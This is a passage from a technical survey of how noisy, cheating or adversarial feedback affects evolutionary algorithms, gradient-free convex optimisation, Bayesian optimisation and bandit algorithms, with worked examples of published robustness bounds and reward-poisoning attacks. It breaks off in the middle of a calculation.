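Antipov, Doerr and Ivanova (2024), in *Already Moderate Population Sizes Provably Yield Strong Robustness to Noise*, study errors that arise when the evaluator scores a slightly altered copy of a string. In one version, the evaluator flips one random bit with probability q before scoring. In another, it flips each of the n bits independently with probability q/n. The algorithm keeps the original string and receives only the altered copy's score.

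The simplest case is the (1+1) algorithm, with one parent and one offspring. On OneMax without noise it needs about n log n evaluations. Antipov and colleagues report proofs by Gießen and Kötzing that it keeps this speed as long as q is at most of the order of 1/n. The running time remains polynomial up to the order of log n / n and is superpolynomial beyond that, growing faster than any fixed power of n. For 1,000 bits, log n / n is about 0.007, or one wrong score in 145. These thresholds ignore constant factors, so they indicate how tolerance changes with n rather than an exact limit.

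A rough calculation explains the threshold. Suppose a small number z of zeros remain. An offspring corrects one of them and changes nothing else with probability about 0.37z/n. The search loses a one when noise lowers the parent's score by 1 and the offspring is truly worse by 1, which happens with probability about 0.37q. The two rates are equal at z = qn, so the number of zeros stays near that value. The chance of finding no zeros at a given moment is about e^(−qn). With 1,000 bits and one wrong score in 1,000, that chance is 37 per cent. With one wrong score in 100, it is about 1 in 22,000. The waiting time, e^(qn), stays polynomial only if qn grows no faster than log n.

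Other problems tolerate even less noise. LeadingOnes, for example, counts the ones before the first zero, so 1110111111 scores 3 despite its nine ones. A single misread bit near the start can erase almost the whole score. According to Antipov and colleagues, the running time of the (1+1) algorithm on this problem increases rapidly once q passes about 1/n², which is one wrong score in a million for 1,000 bits.

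More offspring make the algorithm much more tolerant of noise. Antipov and colleagues prove that a (1+λ) algorithm with λ at least C ln n, for a suitable constant C, can solve OneMax in the same order of running time as without noise, even when each evaluation is noisy with constant probability. If λ is of the order of log n, the algorithm needs about n log n evaluations, which is the best possible order for unbiased algorithms that rely only on mutation. They prove the same for the (1,λ) algorithm. Gießen and Kötzing's earlier guarantee required far more offspring, about (n log n)/q per generation under one-bit noise, which is 69,000 for 1,000 bits and q = 0.1, again ignoring constants.

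Exact copies of the parent protect the search here, although they trap it when a false score is consistent. With twenty offspring, about seven are copies of the parent. If noise affects a tenth of the scores, the chance that no copy gets an accurate score is about 1 in 3,000. With only five offspring it is about 13 per cent, so the search loses progress much more often. This chance shrinks exponentially as the number of offspring, λ, grows, so λ needs to grow only with the logarithm of n.

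The proof must also account for offspring that look better than they are. Antipov and colleagues treat the true offspring, which the algorithm cannot see, as a mixture of the parent and the noisy version that the evaluator scored. If the parent and the noisy version agree on a bit, the true offspring almost certainly has the same bit, and if they differ, either mutation or noise caused the difference. When mutation flips an average of one bit per string and noise flips 0.1, about 91 per cent (1/1.1) of the apparent changes are real. Selecting the offspring that looks best therefore still leads to real progress.

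Noise in a tenth of the scores falsifies about two of the twenty scores in each generation, and the search still performs well. A strong attacker, who sees the offspring before altering any scores, can control the search with just one false score per generation. By reporting the offspring closest to a target string as the best, the attacker chooses every parent, and the search approaches that target as quickly as it would normally approach the optimum. Deflation is much harder against this algorithm, because the attacker has to lower the scores of about seven copies as well as any real improvements.

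### Whether to score the parent again

Antipov and colleagues have the (1+λ) algorithm score its parent again in every generation. Otherwise, one falsely good score for the parent could make all its offspring seem worse, and the search could stay stuck for a long time.

Yet not scoring the parent again can help under random noise, because each new score is another chance for an error to make the algorithm discard a good parent. Suppose a 100-bit parent has 98 ones, its offspring has 97, and noise flips one random bit in a tenth of evaluations. If the algorithm scores both, it accepts the worse offspring about 9 per cent of the time. If it has stored the parent's correct score of 98, it does so only 0.3 per cent of the time, because noise would have to flip one of the offspring's three zeros.

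Near the optimum most bits are ones, so this noise nearly always lowers scores. A stored score is rarely too high, and never by more than one point. An overrated parent therefore blocks progress only until the search finds a string whose true score is one point higher.

This advantage disappears if an attacker can inflate scores. The attacker can report the maximum score for a bad parent once, and an algorithm that stores the score will then keep that parent permanently. If the algorithm rescores the parent every generation, the attacker has to supply a new false score each time to keep it in place.

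Some attackers can only lower scores, such as a jammer who can slow a radio link but not speed it up. If the algorithm stores an honest score for the parent, such an attacker can hide improvements by lowering the scores of better offspring, but cannot make the search accept offspring worse than the parent. If the algorithm scores the parent again, the attacker can lower that score along with those of the better offspring, and so move the search towards worse solutions. One compromise is to store several scores for the parent and use their median, which resists false scores in both directions as long as the attacker can corrupt fewer than half of them.

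### Cheating volunteers

Evolutionary search is easy to spread over many computers because each can score a different candidate. Volunteer projects use this to obtain cheap computing power. MilkyWay@Home, for example, fits models of our galaxy on volunteers' machines and has to validate the results they send back. According to *Convergence Analysis of Evolutionary Algorithms in the Presence of Crash-Faults and Cheaters* (Muszynski, Varrette, Bouvry and colleagues, 2012), most volunteers who cheat want the rewards that projects offer, such as credit for completed work, while doing little or none of the work.

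They distinguish two kinds of failure. In a crash fault, a computer drops out and the search loses its data and some of its work. In a cheating fault, the computer returns an altered result, so the search may act on a wrong score. They prove that evolutionary algorithms can converge despite such faults.

Muszynski's 2015 thesis, *Cheating-Tolerance of Parallel and Distributed Evolutionary Algorithms*, extends this analysis, starting with the (1+1) algorithm and then covering whole populations. It proves that some algorithms converge under cheating and others do not, and finds that the selection mechanism is crucial.

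OneMax shows why selection matters. Suppose that mutation can produce any string and that honest volunteers score a fixed share of the candidates. The search will eventually produce the perfect string and receive an honest score for it. But suppose a (1+1) algorithm stores its scores and a cheater has already reported the maximum for a poor string. If the algorithm accepts ties, the perfect string replaces the poor one, but another cheater can later displace it by reporting the maximum for a different poor string. If the algorithm rejects ties, the perfect string never replaces the poor one. Neither rule is enough to make the search settle on the perfect string, but scoring the parent again can expose the false maximum.

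Cotta (2023), in *On the Performance of Evolutionary Algorithms with Unreliable Fitness Information*, ran experiments with two kinds of cheater. A "randomizer" wants to look busy without doing the work, and returns the true fitness of some other candidate that the search has already scored. An "inverter" wants to do damage, and turns the scale upside down. If the scores so far range from f_min to f_max, it reports a candidate with true fitness f as

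f_max − (f − f_min)

If scores range from 40 to 90, a good candidate with a score of 85 would appear to score 45, and a poor one with a score of 45 would appear to score 85.

Cotta's algorithm had a population of 100 strings of 100 bits each. It used binary tournaments, crossover and mutation, and always carried its best-scoring candidates forward. Each evaluation returned a false result with probability p. Cotta tested values of p from 0 to 0.5 in steps of 0.05, with 50 runs per value and a million evaluations per run.

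On OneMax, inverters hardly affected the best true fitness that the search found, except at extreme values of p, but they made the search much slower. At the higher values of p, reaching a solution of a given quality took up to nearly ten times as many evaluations, and in some cases the search never got close to the optimum. The population also stayed much more varied than usual, because it contained candidates that survived because of false fitness scores, which Cotta calls "impostors".

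Performance fell much more on LeadingOnes. The search no longer found the optimum reliably at any p above 0, and its results got considerably worse as p rose. This is probably because inverters inflate only the scores of poor candidates, which are common on LeadingOnes even late in the search. On OneMax, most offspring of a parent with a score of 95 score nearly as well. An inverter reports low scores for them, so the search loses some good candidates but accepts few poor ones. On LeadingOnes, mutation alone damages the leading ones of a parent with a score of 80 about 55 per cent of the time. If it flips the fifth bit, the true score falls to 4, and an inverter that has received scores from 0 to 80 reports 76.

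These cheaters are much less dangerous than a strong attacker because they act at random, don't coordinate, and don't wait for a critical moment. Tournament selection in a population of 100 also selects each candidate with a falsely high score as a parent only a few times. The good results on OneMax at high values of p are therefore weak evidence that the algorithm would withstand an attacker who picks the right candidate at the right time. Cotta also warns against treating cheating as ordinary noise, since false scores need not cluster around the true fitness. Averaging more of them may not improve the learner's estimate of it.

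### Attacking the network

In the algorithm Cotta tested, any candidate could mate with any other. A cellular evolutionary algorithm instead places candidates on a grid and lets each one mate only with its neighbours. Muszynski, Varrette and colleagues (2015), in *Distributed Cellular Evolutionary Algorithms in a Byzantine Environment*, tested such algorithms on a set of standard problems and found that they too were resilient to cheating. The grid limits the influence of a false score, which can win comparisons only in its own neighbourhood.

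Muszynski's thesis also analyses the Evolvable Agent model, which has no fixed grid and instead uses a gossip protocol called Newscast to decide which computers exchange candidates. In Newscast, computers regularly swap information with a few others and so learn whom they can contact. The thesis sets out the conditions the search needs to converge in a hostile environment, and shows that attackers can affect its evolution only by tampering with these connections.

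Muszynski then designed an attack that splits the network and found that very few naive cheaters were enough to defeat the protocol. Once the network splits, a good candidate in one part can no longer spread to the others. Each part continues with a smaller population and fewer features to combine, even if every reported fitness score is correct. The thesis proposes countermeasures that make the protocol more robust.

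Such attacks are a borderline case of feedback corruption. The cheaters control which candidates, and therefore which scores, each computer receives, without having to alter any score. Checking fitness values alone would not reveal these attacks.

### Byzantine-resilient evolutionary search

Computer scientists call a machine Byzantine if it may behave in any way, including sending different messages to different machines. Earlier researchers developed methods to protect distributed learning from such machines when it uses gradients, which describe how a small change in each setting would affect the score. A coordinator can limit the influence of outliers when combining gradients from many machines, for instance by taking medians. Evolutionary search has no gradients to combine, and the median of several computer programs or network designs usually has no meaning.

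*Byzantine-Resilient Learning Beyond Gradients* (Kucharavy, Monti and Guerraoui, 2023) therefore has the machines agree on the model itself, which it calls model-consensus. This extends the classical consensus problem, in which honest machines must agree on a common value even though others misbehave. The paper shows how to combine (1,λ) search with existing consensus algorithms and gives proofs for two versions.

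One version uses total order broadcast, which ensures that all honest machines receive the same messages in the same order. If they start from the same parent and apply the same selection rule, they choose the same next parent. A cheater can no longer send a high score to half of the machines and a low one to the rest. The other version uses proof-of-work leader election, in which machines compete to solve a computational puzzle and the winner leads the next step. A cheater cannot win more often by inventing extra identities, because the chance of winning depends on computing power.

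The (1,λ) algorithm suits this approach because each generation has a single parent, so the machines only have to agree on that parent. However, honest machines can all agree on a parent with a false fitness score if they accept another machine's score without checking it. They can check the score themselves if they have the same evaluation program and data, although this repeats some of the work. Even this check fails if the attacker has corrupted the shared data, because every honest machine then calculates the same wrong score.

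## Numerical optimisation: how small errors in reported values reverse the search direction

Hill climbing and most evolutionary algorithms use scores only to decide which candidate is better. When the settings are continuous, such as a temperature or a dose, a learner can also use the size of the difference. It changes a setting slightly, divides the change in the score by the change in the setting, and moves in the direction that improves the score. Dividing by such a small change magnifies errors in the scores, so an attacker who alters two scores very slightly can make the learner move in the wrong direction.

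### The error in an estimated slope

Suppose the score is a cost that the learner wants to minimise, and f(x) is the true cost at setting x. The learner estimates the slope at x from two values a distance h apart:

(f(x + h) − f(x)) / h

This estimate has two sources of error. The first is curvature. If the slope changes by at most L per unit of x, then f(x + h) lies at most Lh²/2 from the straight line through x, and dividing by h leaves an error of at most Lh/2. The second is the attacker, who can alter each reported value by up to Δ. Raising one value and lowering the other changes the estimate by 2Δ/h. The total error is therefore at most

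Lh/2 + 2Δ/h

A smaller h reduces the first term and increases the second. The sum is smallest when the two are equal, at h = 2√(Δ/L), where it is 2√(LΔ). With L = 1 and Δ = 0.0001, the best h is 0.02 and the error in the estimated slope can still reach 0.02, which is 200 times the error in the values. A slope gentler than 0.02 can therefore be estimated with the wrong sign if the curvature and the errors in the values both shift the estimate towards the opposite sign.

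For example, let f(x) = x²/2, which has its minimum at 0, and suppose the learner is at x = −0.015. The true slope is −0.015, so the learner should move right. It estimates the slope from the values of f at −0.015 and 0.005, which are 0.0001125 and 0.0000125. If an attacker swaps these values, each changes by 0.0001, but the estimated slope becomes +0.005 and the learner moves left, away from the minimum.

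This reversal does little harm. The attacker can only push the search to about 0.02 from the minimum, where the slope becomes too steep to reverse and the function is just 0.0002 above its lowest value. Long, gentle slopes are more dangerous. If the function falls by 0.009 per unit over a distance of 10, the same errors can keep the learner at the top, 0.09 above the lowest value. With a step of 1 instead of 0.02, the learner could easily detect the slope, but it would have to know that the function is nearly straight.

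### Why more settings make the search easier to mislead

A learner with only one setting to tune doesn't need to estimate slopes. It can try 101 evenly spaced values and keep the one with the lowest reported cost. If each report is off by at most Δ, the true cost of that value is at most 2Δ above the lowest true cost among the 101. With 100 settings and ten values for each, there are 10¹⁰⁰ combinations, which is too many to try, so the learner has to use slopes to choose a search direction.

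When there are many settings, the objective changes slowly in most directions. Suppose it changes by 0.009 per unit of each of 10,000 settings, rising for some and falling for others. In the best direction, which adjusts every setting so as to lower the objective, it falls by 0.9 per unit of distance. The learner doesn't know that direction. If it moves one setting by 0.02, the objective changes by 0.00018, and an error of 0.0001 in each of the two reported values can reverse the sign. A random mixture of increases and decreases typically does no better, because most of the effects cancel and the slope is again around 0.009.

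Dvinskikh, Tominin and colleagues (2023), in *Gradient-Free Optimization for Non-Smooth Minimax Problems with Maximum Value of Adversarial Noise*, analyse a learner that uses random directions. It draws a direction e of length 1, obtains the reported costs F on either side of x, and estimates the gradient, the list of slopes for all d settings, as

(d / 2τ) · (F(x + τe) − F(x − τe)) · e

where τ is the distance to each side. The factor d is needed because a random direction captures only 1/d of the gradient on average. It also magnifies false values, which can change the estimate by up to dΔ/τ. Most of that change is harmless, since a random direction is nearly perpendicular to the one leading to the solution. What remains is about √d · Δ/τ. A larger τ shrinks it but blurs the function, which adds an error proportional to τ.

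If the function's final value has to be within ε of the minimum, balancing these two errors gives a tolerance for Δ of the order of ε²/√d, with about d/ε² evaluations. This result requires the function to be convex, meaning that it has no separate valleys, and its slope to be bounded. Increasing d from 100 settings to 10,000 cuts the tolerated error to a tenth. Earlier analyses with the same number of evaluations guaranteed success only for errors of about ε²/d^(3/2), and later ε²/d. With ε = 0.1 and 10,000 settings, ignoring constants, the guaranteed tolerance rose from 0.00000001 to 0.000001 and then to 0.0001.

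### Erroneous oracles

Singer and Vondrák (2015), in *Information-theoretic lower bounds for convex optimization with erroneous oracles*, proved limits on how much error any algorithm can tolerate. The algorithm gets the function's values from an oracle, which may return any value within a fixed distance of the true one and gives the same answer whenever it is queried at the same point.

Their proof hides a very simple function. Take n settings between 0 and 1 and split them at random into two equal groups, A and B. The true cost is

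f(x) = 1/2 + (sum of the settings in A − sum of the settings in B) / n

The best choice sets every member of A to 0 and every member of B to 1, for a cost of 0. A learner that doesn't know the groups will nearly always pick settings for which the two sums almost cancel, so the true cost is close to 1/2. In all such cases the oracle reports exactly 1/2, so the learner gains no information about the groups and its next choice is no better informed than its first.

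With 10,000 settings, the true cost of a blind choice typically differs from 0.5 by 0.005 or less, and the chance that it falls outside the range 0.45 to 0.55 is less than one in a billion billion. If the oracle reports 0.5 for every true cost in that range, a million evaluations would almost certainly all return 0.5, and the learner would finish with a cost of at least 0.45 when 0 was available. The attacker has to know the groups but doesn't have to watch the search, because the false values are fixed in advance.

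In general, Singer and Vondrák show that errors slightly larger than 1/√n can keep a learner almost 1/2 away from the minimum unless it makes exponentially many evaluations. The result holds even when the function is a straight slope, as in their proof. The errors cannot be independent and random, because the learner could then reduce them by averaging many nearby points and eventually detect the groups. Even with fixed errors, the learner can end up close to the true minimum if the false values themselves form a convex function, because it can minimise that function instead.

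### The largest error an efficient search can tolerate

Pasechnyuk-Vilensky, Pavlov and colleagues (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Upper Bounds for Deterministic Noise in Zeroth-Order Convex Optimization*, give the current bounds for errors of this kind. They define the maximum admissible level of noise as the largest error at which some algorithm, with a given number of evaluations T, still comes within ε of the minimum with a given probability. The function is convex on a ball of radius R in n dimensions. If its slope is at most M, the level is at most of the order of

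ε²√ℓ / (√n · M · R) + εℓ / n

where ℓ is the logarithm of 2(T + 1) divided by the required probability of success. For example, let M and R be 1, n be 10,000, ε be 0.1 and the required probability be 90 per cent. With the paper's constants, errors of 0.0013 defeat every algorithm limited to a million evaluations. A billion evaluations raise that figure only to 0.0017, because T enters through its logarithm. The result requires n to be more than about 32ℓ, or roughly 470 in the first case, so it doesn't contradict the success of a simple scan with one setting.

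The learner can tolerate more error when the function satisfies stronger assumptions. If the curvature has an upper limit, the learner can take wider steps without the curvature misleading it, so false values matter less. A lower limit, called strong convexity, also helps because it rules out long, gentle slopes. Pasechnyuk-Vilensky and colleagues show that simple two-point methods come close to their upper bounds over wide ranges of these quantities, so the bounds cannot be much too pessimistic there.

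*Minimax Oracle Call Complexity, Rounds and Admissible Noise* (Loginov, Dvinskikh and colleagues, 2026) extends the analysis to functions whose curvature changes slowly, which allows a more accurate slope estimate. Suppose the curvature changes by at most 1 per unit, and the learner estimates the slope by comparing the values at x − h and x + h. The effect of constant curvature cancels, so the error is at most h²/6 + Δ/h. With Δ = 0.0001, the best h is about 0.067 and the error is at most about 0.0022, compared with 0.02 before.

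The table gives the order of the tolerated error for each kind of convex function. It leaves out constants and logarithms and sets all other quantities to 1. The first three rows come from Pasechnyuk-Vilensky and colleagues and the last from Loginov and colleagues.

| Limits on the function | Tolerated error | With ε = 0.01 and n = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Slope | the larger of ε²/√n and ε/n | 0.000001 |
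| Curvature, from above | ε^(3/2)/√n | 0.00001 |
| Curvature, from above and below | ε/√n | 0.0001 |
| Curvature, from above and below, and its rate of change | ε^(3/4)/√n | 0.0003 |

Even unlimited smoothness would only bring the last figure to about 0.001, because the √n remains. Loginov and colleagues also allow ordinary random noise, so the search needs many evaluations. For the last row, the number grows as n²/ε^(3/2), which is about 100 billion in this example. More smoothness lowers the power of ε but generally not the power of n.

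Their model separates two kinds of false value. An adaptive error is limited in size but may depend on the setting and on the learner's random draws, as with a strong attacker. The table's last row covers this kind. A systematic error is fixed before the search and may be large, but can only change gradually from one setting to the next. If the curvature is at least α, the learner can tolerate a systematic error with a slope of the order of √(αε), however many settings there are.

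That limit follows from comparing two functions, α(x − a)²/2 and α(x + a)²/2, which have their minima at a and −a. If the attacker adds a line of slope αa to the first and subtracts it from the second, the two produce identical values. Any answer then lies at least a from one of the two minima, where it exceeds that function's minimum value by at least αa²/2. To guarantee an answer within ε of the minimum value, the learner needs the slope of the false line to be at most √(2αε), however many evaluations it makes. With α = 1 and ε = 0.01, the limit is about 0.14. A false line with a slope just below this would change the reported values by about 1.4 over a distance of 10, yet the learner could still find a nearly optimal point. Jagged errors thousands of times smaller can defeat the search when there are many settings to tune.

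### Bayesian optimisation

Some evaluations are too expensive to make by the million, such as chemical experiments or long training runs. Bayesian optimisation makes each one count by fitting a statistical model, usually a Gaussian process, to all past scores. For every setting x the model gives a predicted score μ(x) and an uncertainty σ(x). A function called the kernel determines how strongly a score at one setting affects the predictions for others. A common method, GP-UCB, then tries the setting with the highest value of

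μ(x) + βσ(x)

where β controls how much the method explores. This is the UCB rule for bandits applied to continuous settings, and higher scores are now better.

The model uses each score to predict many others, so one false score also distorts predictions for settings the learner has never tried. Suppose the uncertainty, measured as a standard deviation, starts at 1 everywhere, the assumed variance of the noise is 0.1, and the kernel is exp(−r²/2) for two settings a distance r apart. If the first score is 1 too low, the prediction falls by 0.91 at that setting, by 0.80 at a distance of 0.5 and by 0.55 at a distance of 1. The uncertainty at a distance of 0.5 falls from 1 to 0.54, just as it would after a true score, because it depends only on which settings the learner has tried. Even a wildly implausible score therefore reduces the uncertainty.

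Bogunovic, Krause and Scarlett (2020), in *Corruption-Tolerant Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization*, tested GP-UCB on a function with two peaks. Whenever the algorithm tried a setting near the higher peak, they lowered the reported score by a third of that peak's height, until the changes totalled 3.5. GP-UCB soon ruled out the higher peak and spent the rest of its 50 steps around the lower one, even though the scores were accurate again by then.

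### Steering the search into a target region

*Adversarial Attacks on Gaussian Process Bandits* (Han and Scarlett, 2021) studies how an attacker can steer the search into a chosen region of settings. The attacker reports scores from a false function, which matches the true function inside the region and gives lower scores wherever the true function would beat the region's best. Once the learner stays in the region, every score it receives is true and the attacker has nothing more to alter.

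They prove a limit on how much the attacker must change the reported values in total. Suppose the false function differs from the true one by at most B₀, is as smooth as the learner's model assumes, and has all its nearly optimal settings inside the target region. If the learner would try at most N₀ clearly inferior settings when optimising an uncorrupted function of this kind, the changes add up to at most B₀N₀. For smooth functions, N₀ grows much more slowly than the length of the search. The result is awkward for designers because a learner that abandons inferior settings sooner can be misled with less total change.

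Han and Scarlett propose three main ways to build the false function:

- Subtraction lowers only the peaks outside the target region. The attacker has to know where they are.
- Clipping caps all scores outside the region at a margin below the best score inside it. This also requires knowledge of the function.
- Aggressive subtraction lowers every score outside the region by the same amount. The attacker needs no detailed knowledge of the function, only an amount that is large enough.

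For example, suppose the best score in the region is 8, the margin is 0.5, and two points outside the region score 10 and 6. Clipping lowers the 10 to 7.5 and leaves the 6 unchanged, while aggressive subtraction of 3 lowers them to 7 and 3.

They tested the attacks on GP-UCB with eleven functions of one to six settings, including two simulations of a robot pushing an object to a target. Searches lasted 100 steps for functions with one or two settings and 250 for the rest. Each attack ran 300 times per function, with 30 levels of aggressiveness and ten starting conditions. On most functions, some version of the attack succeeded by changing the reported scores by a total of about one function range (the difference between the highest and lowest true scores) or less. Over 100 steps, a total of one range averages 1 per cent of the range per step.

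Clipping usually gave the best results for the amount of corruption it used. It did worse on a function shaped like an upside-down bowl, where scores kept rising beyond the target region. Clipping flattened the top of the bowl into a plateau, which the learner probably spent a long time exploring. Aggressive subtraction kept the bowl's shape, so the learner could rule out settings outside the region sooner.

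Cautious attacks could require the most corruption in total. With a margin of zero, the best settings outside the target region looked exactly as good as the best one inside, so GP-UCB kept returning to them and the attacker had to corrupt the feedback each time. Han and Scarlett conclude that an attacker who is unsure should choose the more aggressive attack. They also tried an attack that became 10 per cent gentler after the algorithm chose from the target region three times in a row, and 10 per cent more aggressive otherwise. On three functions with a single setting, this rescued many attacks that had started at a poor level of aggression.

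Choosing a kernel suited to smoother functions made GP-UCB easier to attack, because the learner explored less. Han and Scarlett tried two simple defences, more exploration and a higher assumed level of noise. Both increased the amount of corruption an attack needed, though more exploration helped only a little. The defences worked better against subtraction, which makes a few local changes that the model can treat as noise, than against attacks that lower scores across most of the range.

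### Keeping the true optimum in play

Bogunovic and colleagues base their defence on a limit to how far the alterations can shift the model. If the alterations total at most C and the model assumes noise of variance λ, no prediction moves by more than Cσ(x)/√λ. They therefore add C/√λ to β, the weight on uncertainty. In the earlier example, with C = 1, this adds 1.7 to the value of a setting at a distance of 0.5, which more than offsets the fall of 0.80. The true optimum remains a candidate until the attacker has used up the budget, and the learner then finds it.

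The extra exploration is wasted if nobody attacks. Their second algorithm, Fast-Slow GP-UCB, runs two copies of the learner. The slow copy chooses the setting in only about one round in C, so it receives little of the corruption. The fast copy may not choose any setting that the slow one has ruled out. If the two contradict each other, the algorithm detects an attack and switches to the cautious version. This only works against a weak attacker, because a strong one who could recognise the slow copy's rounds would use the whole corruption budget in them.

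In both algorithms, C multiplies a term that grows at least as fast as √T, where T is the number of rounds. *A Robust Phased Elimination Algorithm for Corruption-Tolerant Gaussian Process Bandits* (Bogunovic, Li and colleagues, 2022) largely removed this growth for smooth functions, even against a strong attacker, provided the learner knows C. Its algorithm tries a small number of settings many times each, averages the scores for each setting, and discards settings that are clearly worse. To shift the average of 100 scores by 0.1, an attacker must change them by a total of 10. The effect of corruption on regret falls from the order of C√(Tγ) to Cγ^(3/2), where γ measures how much T scores can reveal about the function. If γ is 20 and T is 50,000, the factor multiplying C drops from 1,000 to about 90, ignoring constants and logarithms.

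They tested the method over 50,000 rounds with budgets of 50 and 100, on an artificial function and a robot-pushing task, each with 100 settings to choose from. A budget of 50 allows an average change of only 0.001 per round, yet four of the five attacks on the artificial function made ordinary GP-UCB lose reward at a steady rate to the end. The new method withstood all five attacks on both tasks, except in two runs with a delayed attack, where it ended on a slightly worse setting. The 2020 method with the larger exploration weight also withstood the attacks, and generally had lower regret than the new method despite its weaker guarantee. They ran both methods with a smaller safety margin than the theory requires, because the full margin proved too cautious, so the proofs don't strictly cover the versions tested.

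A limit C on total corruption gives little protection against a few enormous errors, since a single one can exceed any reasonable C. *Robust Bayesian Optimisation with Unbounded Corruptions* (2025) instead limits the number of false scores and lets each be of any size. Its two algorithms provably keep average regret falling towards zero with up to about T^(1/4) and T^(1/7) false scores respectively. When no scores are false, the added robustness does not weaken the guarantee. For 10,000 rounds, ignoring constants, these limits are about ten and four false scores. In the experiments, the algorithms tolerated about T^(1/3), or roughly 22. An attacker who slightly changes every score outside a target region, as in aggressive subtraction, could soon exceed any of these numbers.

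## Bandit algorithms: steering nearly every choice at small total cost

An attacker who steers Bayesian optimisation into a target region needs to alter feedback only while the learner still tries settings outside it. The same effect is simpler in bandit problems, because an arm's score gives no information about the other arms, and researchers have worked out almost exactly how much total change such an attack requires. In 2018, Jun and colleagues proved the central result, that an attacker can make epsilon-greedy or UCB choose an inferior target arm in nearly every round while the total size of the changes grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds.

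This attacker is strong because they see each choice before altering its score and can change the score by any amount. Many real scoring systems would limit the size of such changes.

### Making the target look best

Suppose first that the attacker knows every arm's true average. The shop now scores its banners by profit per visitor, which can be negative when customers return goods. Banners A, B and C earn 10, 8 and 5 pence on average, and the attacker wants the shop to show C. The attacker takes 6 pence off the reported profit whenever the shop shows A and 4 pence whenever it shows B, but leaves C's scores unchanged. The reported averages are then 4, 4 and 5 pence, so C appears to be the best banner by a penny.

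Jun and colleagues call this the oracle attack. To make the target lead arm i by a margin s, the attacker lowers each reward from arm i by gᵢ + s, where gᵢ is the amount by which arm i's true average exceeds the target's. An arm that already trails the target by more than s needs no change.

Low regret then helps the attacker. The shop's algorithm receives exactly the scores it would receive if C really were the best banner, so its regret guarantee holds as if C were the best. Suppose the algorithm guarantees a regret of at most 500 pence over a million visitors. Each display of A or B appears to lose 1 penny, so the shop shows them at most 500 times in total. The attacker changes at most 500 scores by at most 6 pence each, or 3,000 pence in all. The shop loses 5 pence on almost every visitor, or nearly 5 million pence.

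More generally, if the algorithm's regret grows with log T, it picks each arm other than the target only about log T times. The attacker acts only when the algorithm picks one of those arms, so the expected attack cost is on the order of log T times the sum of gᵢ + s over those arms.

An attacker who doesn't know the averages might take the same amount off every arm except the target. Taking off 4 pence leaves reported averages of 6, 4 and 5, so the shop settles on A. The attack fails, and the total change to the feedback keeps growing because the attacker takes off 4 pence for nearly every visitor. Taking off 6 pence works, though it lowers B by 2 pence more than necessary. Jun and colleagues prove that a constant reduction succeeds only if it exceeds the largest gap between the target and a better arm, which is 5 pence here. At exactly 5 pence, A and C tie, and a low-regret learner need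 not choose C. *Data Poisoning Attacks on Stochastic Bandits* (Liu and Shroff, 2019) similarly proves that if the attacker uses a different amount for each arm, each better arm's reduction must exceed that arm's own gap with the target.

The attacker could instead leave A and B alone and add 6 pence whenever the shop shows C. C would then appear to earn 11 pence and become the shop's usual choice. But the attacker would then have to pay 6 pence for almost every visitor, or about 6 million pence per million visitors, so the total cost grows in proportion to T. Lowering the rewards of the other arms is cheap because the learner stops choosing them once the attack succeeds. If the attacker plants records before the learner starts, however, *Beyond Reward Suppression* proves that the cheapest attack may have to promote the target.

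Seeing each choice first also keeps the total corruption low, because a weak attacker's planned changes to A would count towards the total even in rounds when the shop shows C. Liu and Shroff say this difference is why their own results point to vulnerability while Lykouris and colleagues could design a robust algorithm.

### Estimating the averages during the attack

An attacker who doesn't know the true averages can estimate them from the genuine rewards. Jun and colleagues allow for the error in these estimates with a confidence term:

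β(N) = √((2σ²/N) · ln(π²KN²/(3δ)))

Here N is the number of genuine rewards seen from an arm, K is the number of arms, and σ measures the noise in the rewards (their standard deviation, if they are normally distributed). With probability at least 1 − δ, the average of every arm's genuine rewards stays within β(N) of that arm's true mean throughout the run. With two arms, σ = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, β is about 0.31 after one reward, 0.053 after 100 and 0.007 after 10,000.

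Against epsilon-greedy, the attacker acts only when the learner picks an arm other than the target. The attacker then lowers the reward just enough to keep that arm's reported average at or below

m* − 2β(n*)

where m* is the target's average so far and n* is the number of times the learner has picked it. The attacker subtracts β twice because the target's average may be up to β too high now and could later fall to β below its true value. If the other arm stays 2β below the target's current average, the target remains ahead even in that case.

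The change itself is

αₜ = max(0, S + rₜ⁰ − n · (m* − 2β(n*)))

where S is the sum of the arm's earlier reported rewards and n counts the picks of that arm, including this one. For example, suppose the target's average is 0 after 100 picks, and the better arm's four reported rewards add up to −0.8. The learner picks the better arm again and the genuine reward is 1. Since β(100) is 0.053, the arm's average may be at most −0.106, so its five rewards may add up to at most −0.53. The genuine reward would bring the sum to 0.2. The attacker therefore lowers it by 0.73, and the learner receives 0.27.

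As a result, epsilon-greedy picks the target in every round in which it goes by the averages. The attacker can't influence the random rounds, but the usual version of the algorithm explores less and less. Let E be the expected number of times that random exploration picks a given arm. Jun and colleagues prove that, for long enough runs and with probability at least 1 − 2δ, the learner picks each arm other than the target fewer than

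N = E + √(3E · ln(K/δ))

times, and that the attack costs at most

G · N + (K − 1) · N · (β(N) + 3β(n*))

where G is the sum of the gaps between the target and the better arms, and n* is now the least number of target picks that the theorem guarantees. If the probability of exploring falls as 1/t, E grows with log T. The cost is then of the order of G log T + σK√(log T), leaving out even slower-growing factors.

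With two arms, a gap of 1, σ = 0.1, δ = 0.05 and an exploration probability of 1/t, E is about 6 after 100,000 rounds. The theorem then allows about 14 picks of the better arm and a total change of about 16.

### The UCB theorem and a worked example

UCB needs a larger reduction, because its bonus can make it return to an arm with a lower average. Jun and colleagues study a version that picks the arm with the largest value of

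mᵢ + 3σ√(ln t / nᵢ)

The attacker leaves the first reward from each arm alone. After that, whenever the learner picks an arm other than the target, the attacker lowers its average to at most

m* − 2β(n*) − Δ₀

where Δ₀ is an extra margin that the attacker chooses. The learner can return to such an arm only when the arm's bonus exceeds Δ₀, which requires

nᵢ < 9σ² ln t / Δ₀²

The bonus grows very slowly with t and shrinks whenever the learner picks the arm, so the learner returns only rarely. The theorem states that, with probability at least 1 − δ, UCB picks each arm other than the target at most

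N = 2 + (9σ²/Δ₀²) · ln T

times. The average change per pick of arm i is at most gᵢ + Δ₀ + 4β(N), so the cost for that arm is at most N times this amount. As before, gᵢ counts as zero for arms that are worse than the target.

For example, take two arms with a gap of 1, σ = 0.1, Δ₀ = 0.1, T = 100,000 and δ = 0.05. Since σ and Δ₀ are equal, the number of picks of the better arm is at most

N = 2 + 9 × ln(100,000) = 2 + 9 × 11.513 = 105.6

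The confidence term is

β(N) = √((2 × 0.01 / 105.6) × ln(π² × 2 × 105.6² / 0.15)) = √(0.0001894 × 14.20) = 0.0519

and the total change is at most

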